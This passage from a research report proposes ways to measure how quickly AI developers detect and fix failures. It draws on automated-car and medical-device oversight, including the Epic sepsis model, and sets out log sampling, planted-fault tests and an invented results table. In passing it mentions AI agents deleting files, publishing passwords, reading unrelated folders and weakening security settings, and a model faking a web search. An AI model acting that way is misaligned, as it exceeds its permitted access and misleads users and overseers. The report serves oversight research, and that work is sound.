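Doctors may ignore a tool they find useless without telling the manufacturer, so a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for only 5.2 per cent of the AI devices it studied, a lower rate than for other devices. This could be because AI devices cause fewer problems or because people notice fewer of them.

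Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers file quarterly updates on changes in a device's training data, the patients it serves and its performance. These updates could reveal a decline in performance that individual reports miss, provided the manufacturer checks the device's results against patient outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis and alerted staff to high scores. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

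Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They measured the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. The model scored 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

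At the alert threshold researchers studied, the sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), even though it flagged 18 per cent of all patients. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. When it gave an alert, the patient had a 12 per cent chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

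Much of the gap between the two sets of results came from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when doctors intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded scores recorded after doctors had acted. Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results ranging from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

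The weakness came from the model's design, so the model probably had it from release. Outsiders waited about three years for the Michigan result, although the hospital records used to find the problem were complete by October 2019. Nurses and doctors saw the alerts every day, but a false alarm on one patient looks much the same whether the model is good or bad.

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals could tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the new version produced about three to seven false alarms for every correct one, against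 six to 13 for the old one.

The new version therefore fixed part of the problem, but not all of it. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations were using it and more than 100 still used the original. An independent study at four health systems confirmed the partial fix about eight years after the original was released. All four had tuned the model, so the study does not show how well the new version works without tuning.

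Some decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device and is therefore exempt from the FDA's requirements both before and after sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The FDA's guidance does treat urgent sepsis alerts as device functions, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers. Even so, a doctor who treats a patient after the software fails to alert may see nothing to report.

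### What the two sectors have measured

| Quantity | Automated cars | AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Usually short for a crash, if the car transmits data; not recorded for the underlying fault | Partly available for single events, but many dates are missing; not recorded for errors visible only across many patients |
| Time to mitigation | Not in crash reports; sometimes in recall filings | Time from clearance to recall, but not from the first failure |
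| Recurrence | Only through special inquiries, such as those into Tesla and Waymo | Repeated recalls, without a consistent way to tell whether the same fault returned |
| Pre-fix harm | Injuries and damage in reported crashes, without mileage | Reported deaths and injuries and the number of units recalled, without the amount of use |

The main difference between the sectors is that failures are easier to see in automated cars than in medical devices. A crash leaves damage and witnesses at a known time and place, but to find a fault in a risk score, someone has to compare thousands of scores with patients' outcomes. Even with cars, a regulator has to connect separate crashes before it can identify a shared cause.

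### Lessons for general-purpose AI

Some failures of general-purpose AI resemble crashes. If an agent deletes a company's files, the company will probably notice within hours, and a rule like NHTSA's could produce useful dates. NHTSA's broad definition of notice would be worth copying, as would the FDA's requirement to state when the manufacturer learned of the event.

Most bad chatbot advice resembles a wrong risk score, because only comparing many answers would show that a new version makes more errors. Checking a random sample of answers could solve this problem, but more incident reports would not.

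That check would be harder than the one in Michigan, where the hospitals had the model's scores, the patients' later diagnoses and an accepted, if imperfect, definition of sepsis. A chatbot's developer may have a record of the advice but no way of knowing whether the user followed it or became ill. A car's sensors can register an impact, but there was no equivalent signal when OpenAI's model got into the Medicare website.

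Cars and medical devices also have a defined purpose, which makes it easier to list the failures that companies must report, whereas people use the same chatbot to write software, discuss their health and plan a holiday. Wei and Heim suggest comparing general-purpose AI to agricultural pesticides, because pesticides can harm both the people who use them and distant consumers. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments contribute to the pesticide reporting system. Information about harm from general-purpose AI is likely to be just as scattered.

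The comparison is too pessimistic about how quickly some AI systems can be replaced. Many hospitals kept Epic's old model for years, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace a faulty version for everyone within days. Copies of an open-weight model are more like privately owned cars that send no data to the manufacturer.

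## A study that could test the claim

Crash reports, recalls, postmortems and incident databases all start from a failure that someone noticed, so they can't show what share of failures people notice early. A study could avoid this problem by listing every release by named developers in a fixed period, before anyone knows which ones will fail, and following each for the same length of time.

Drug researchers have used both starting points. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* started with drugs that had already been withdrawn, and found a median of 18 years from launch to first withdrawal. The delays seemed shorter for newer drugs, but right truncation would produce the same pattern, because a sample of withdrawn drugs leaves out newer drugs that will be withdrawn later.

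*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covered all 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster procedure between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, such as a new warning, after a median of 2.2 years, and 16 had none. A list of known problems would give only the 2.2-year median. Because the study also included the 16 drugs with no safety action, a reader can work out that about half of all 52 drugs had a safety action within 3.8 years.

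### Choosing releases and fixing the rules

An AI study could cover every release by five developers in the first half of 2027. It would follow each release for a year and each fix for another 180 days, and keep looking for old failures in successor models. It should count as releases any changes to a model's standing instructions, like those that caused Grok's failures, and models in internal use, like the one that got into the Medicare website. The researchers should also name any developer that refuses to take part, since careful developers are more likely to agree.

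OpenAI has already done part of such a study on its own products, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied one fixed set of tests for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to four releases, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They found one significant new kind of misbehaviour, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. But they measured how often misbehaviour occurred, not how soon OpenAI noticed it. They also left out business customers, the coding product and temporary chats, where quiet failures could be just as common.

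The researchers should define failure modes, severity levels and the detection event (here, developer awareness) before they see any data. Three severity levels are enough:

- Minor: an inconvenience or a loss that people can easily reverse.
- Serious: lasting harm to someone's health, money, rights or reputation, or a serious breach of security.
- Critical: a death, a life-threatening injury or the disruption of an essential service.

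The researchers should also classify each failure as visible or quiet. A failure is visible if an affected person could recognise it from a single case, and quiet if recognising it takes a comparison or outside knowledge. Whoever classifies the failures must not know the detection dates. Otherwise they might call a failure quiet because it took a long time to find, which would make the result circular.

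*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) shows why it helps to fix the analysis rules early. Wu built a monitor for false but plausible output from an AI agent system and decided how to analyse its alarms before reading the results. The monitor raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, so under the rules Wu had to report its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined, rather than as the better-sounding "no false alarms".

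### Finding what the developers missed

Ordinary detection will miss some failures, so the study needs its own methods for finding them. If the researchers find a failure first, they should tell the developer immediately and record the developer's detection time as right-censored, such as "not detected by day 210".

Each month, an outside team would use AI to review a random sample of each release's stored logs, and people would read the conversations it flagged. Williams and colleagues set out to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of conversations, or about one in 33,000. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case. Sampling 40 releases at that rate would require 4 million conversations a month. If AI review costs one cent per conversation, the monthly bill would be $40,000. If the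 AI flags one conversation in a thousand, people would have to read 4,000 a month, which is about two full-time jobs at five minutes per conversation. Anthropic used a similar two-stage search.

Deleted logs are a bigger obstacle than cost. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default, so a quarterly search would miss most of them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a policy that lets eligible customers have none of their prompts or answers kept after processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from business customers who use two of its most capable models. Researchers could ask some users for permission to keep a small sample of their logs for longer, though people who agree may use the system differently.

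Searchers also need the original conversations, not just those that a developer's filters flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the blocking and logging of flagged traffic until April 2026. To protect privacy, searchers could read the conversations on the developer's computers, with names removed, and take away only counts and approved excerpts.

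The researchers would plant faults at precisely known times and measure how long the developer takes to notice them. For example, they could feed simulated conversations with wrong medicine doses into the developer's monitoring system and have testers complain about some of them. No real user should see a planted fault. One or two people at the developer would hold the full list of planted faults, so that staff do not shut down a real service because of a test.

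The main drawbacks are that staff spend time investigating false problems and lose some trust in later alarms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) advises developers to recalibrate their alert thresholds after model updates, and that would also be a good time to repeat the planted tests.

Planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review computer-chip designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs, perhaps because a planted fault often changed just one visible symbol. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found a similar difference in ordinary software, where tools tend to plant faults in places that are easy to reach. Both results suggest that detection times for planted failures will underestimate those for real ones.

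Basing planted cases on real failures and real conversations should reduce this bias. It would also make the cases harder to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of the conventional test transcripts and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests.

Audits and user surveys can reveal harm that logs don't record. For example, auditors can give a hiring tool matched applications that differ only in age and compare the outcomes, and researchers can ask users what they did with a chatbot's advice.

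A general survey is too small to find rare harms. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults about AI. If a failure had harmed one adult in 10,000, a random sample of that size would have a 60 per cent chance of including nobody who was harmed. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person would require about 30,000 people, which would cost about $300,000 at $10 per response. Inviting people who used the affected feature would be cheaper.

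Surveys should also reach relatives, because a harmed person may not recognise the problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 first- and second-hand reports. Its form for second-hand accounts asked whether the person had become isolated and how their behaviour had changed. Because people chose whether to report, the results cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is, but they can help auditors decide what to look for.

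If a developer refuses access to its logs, outsiders can test its models on public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. This method can give a rough failure rate, but it can't show when a failure was detected.

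### The minimum record

The study needs one record for each failure mode, with these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Developer, product, version and release date |
| Failure mode | What goes wrong, and which incidents count as the same failure |
| Severity | Minor, serious or critical |
| Visibility | Visible or quiet |
| Onset | Earliest and latest possible dates |
| First outside report | Date and source |
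| Detection | Date the developer became aware, or the last date it was still unaware |
| Found by | Monitor, user, outside researcher, log search, audit or survey |
| Mitigation | Date the harm stopped or fell sharply, and how |
| Declared fix | Date and announced scope |
| Verified fix | Date, tester and share of the failure remaining |
| Exposure | Amount of use between onset and mitigation |
| Pre-fix harm | Amount of each kind of harm, with a range |
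| Recurrence | Dates of new incidents, and the date observation ended |

Releases without a known failure also need a record because, as *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* states, "No report does not equal no occurrence." The record should state what the researchers searched, how many cases they checked and which logs were missing. Planted failures belong in a separate file, since they did no harm and would distort the averages.

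### Proposed thresholds

The limits below are proposals to show how a test could work. Bajaj similarly sets limits in advance, with a "failure budget" of one severity-weighted failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as medical triage and five for customer service. Those budgets limit how often a system fails, while the limits proposed here apply to what happens after a failure.

| Quantity | Target for a minor failure | Target for a serious failure |
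|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 30 days from onset | 7 days from onset |
| Time to mitigation | 14 days from detection | 7 days from detection |
| Recurrence | None within 180 days of the fix | None within 180 days of the fix |
| Pre-fix harm | At most 10% of the harm expected in a year without a fix | At most 10% of the harm expected in a year without a fix |

For each quantity, researchers would accept the claim if at least 80 per cent of failures met the target and reject it if fewer than 50 per cent did. Results in between would be inconclusive. Critical failures would need individual investigation, because a percentage based on two or three cases means little.

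### An invented result

Suppose the study follows 40 releases and records 20 failure modes, none of them critical. Developers find 16 and declare them all fixed. The researchers find the other four.

| Failure | Type | Days from onset to detection | Days from onset to mitigation | Returned within 180 days | Pre-fix harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund deadline | Visible, minor | 1 | 2 | No | 0.5% |
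| Insulting translation | Visible, minor | 1 | 1 | No | 0.3% |
| Replies in the wrong language | Visible, minor | 1 | 3 | No | 0.8% |
| Excessive flattery | Visible, minor | 2 | 4 | No | 1.1% |
| Duplicate shopping orders | Visible, minor | 2 | 3 | No | 0.8% |
| Agent deletes files | Visible, serious | 1 | 2 | No | 0.5% |
| Sexualised images of real people | Visible, serious | 2 | 9 | Yes | 59% |
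| Agent publishes passwords | Visible, serious | 3 | 4 | No | 1.1% |
| False emergency calls | Visible, serious | 1 | 1 | No | 0.3% |
| Invented court cases | Visible, serious | 5 | 20 | Yes | 5.5% |
| Outdated tax limit | Quiet, minor | 38 | 41 | No | 11% |
| Real sources, wrong findings | Quiet, minor | 75 | 110 | Yes | 30% |
| Agent reads unrelated folders | Quiet, minor | Not by 150 | Not by 150 | – | At least 41% |
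| Bias towards dearer products | Quiet, minor | Not by 240 | Not by 240 | – | At least 66% |
| Worse answers in Welsh | Quiet, minor | Not by 300 | Not by 300 | – | At least 82% |
| Agent weakens security settings | Quiet, serious | 29 | 33 | No | 9% |
| Wrong dose for children | Quiet, serious | 64 | 70 | No | 19% |
| Companion reinforces delusions | Quiet, serious | 95 | 130 | Yes | 36% |
| Summaries omit drug warnings | Quiet, serious | 120 | 131 | Yes | 36% |
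| Hiring tool marks down older people | Quiet, serious | Not by 210 | Not by 210 | – | At least 58% |

The harm shares assume a steady rate over a year, except for the images, where harm halves every week. Counting the failures that met each target gives:

| Target met | Visible, minor | Visible, serious | Quiet, minor | Quiet, serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
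| Mitigation | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| No recurrence | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Pre-fix harm | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The claim passes every test for minor visible failures. For serious visible failures, it passes every test except recurrence, which is undecided because two of the five failures came back. For quiet failures, it fails the tests for detection and harm before the fix, and the other two are undecided.

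A list of only the 16 failures that developers found would give a median detection time of 2.5 days. Including the other four raises the median to 17 days, which is far from the medians for both visible failures (1.5 days) and quiet ones (about 108 days).

Ten failures of each type are enough to reject the claim but not to confirm it. If none of the ten quiet failures is detected on time, the true share detected on time is below about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, well under the rejection limit of 50 per cent. But if all ten visible failures are detected on time, the true share could still be as low as 74 per cent. Showing that it is at least 80 per cent would take 14 on-time detections without a miss.

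The delays for quiet failures are invented, but there is some evidence that such delays can last weeks or months. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a single AI agent system. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output as a user eventually found about 70 per cent of them. Wu included only failures with a completed postmortem, so any that were still undiscovered are missing.

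### Objections

Developers could try to exploit the definitions. *Surveillance of bloodstream infections in pediatric cancer centers* describes a similar temptation for American hospitals, where public reporting and payment penalties created a reason to question whether an infection really came from a catheter. The study design removes much of this risk because outsiders classify the failures under rules they wrote in advance. Developers could still lobby for lenient rules before the study begins, so the researchers should also publish the results under stricter rules.

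Publishing the figures could also lead developers to look less hard for failures. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits recorded more infections. Donker, Smieszek and colleagues (2019), in *Using hospital network-based surveillance for antimicrobial resistance as a more robust alternative*, suggest that hospitals test patients who were previously in other hospitals, so that careful testing doesn't hurt a hospital's own score. They calculated that 41 of England's 155 hospital organisations could provide estimates for all 155.

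Because outsiders also search for failures, a developer that stops looking gets long detection times instead of a clean record, provided it keeps its logs. But the study cannot stop developers from avoiding risky but useful work. In a survey cited by *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk patient if the results for that operation were public. An AI developer might similarly block all questions about medicines.

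This design would still leave too few severe failures to test the claim on them. If none of 40 releases has a critical failure, the true share of releases with one could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Larger log samples help, but they can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but this requires knowing roughly which conversations are risky. Until there are enough cases, the study should report its verdict on critical failures as undefined.

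The study also cannot show that later systems will fail in the same way. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between their test environment and the live service, which they can correct. But they caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Following a new group of releases every six months would show whether detection is getting slower. But each group needs a year of follow-up, and by then developers will probably have replaced many of its models.
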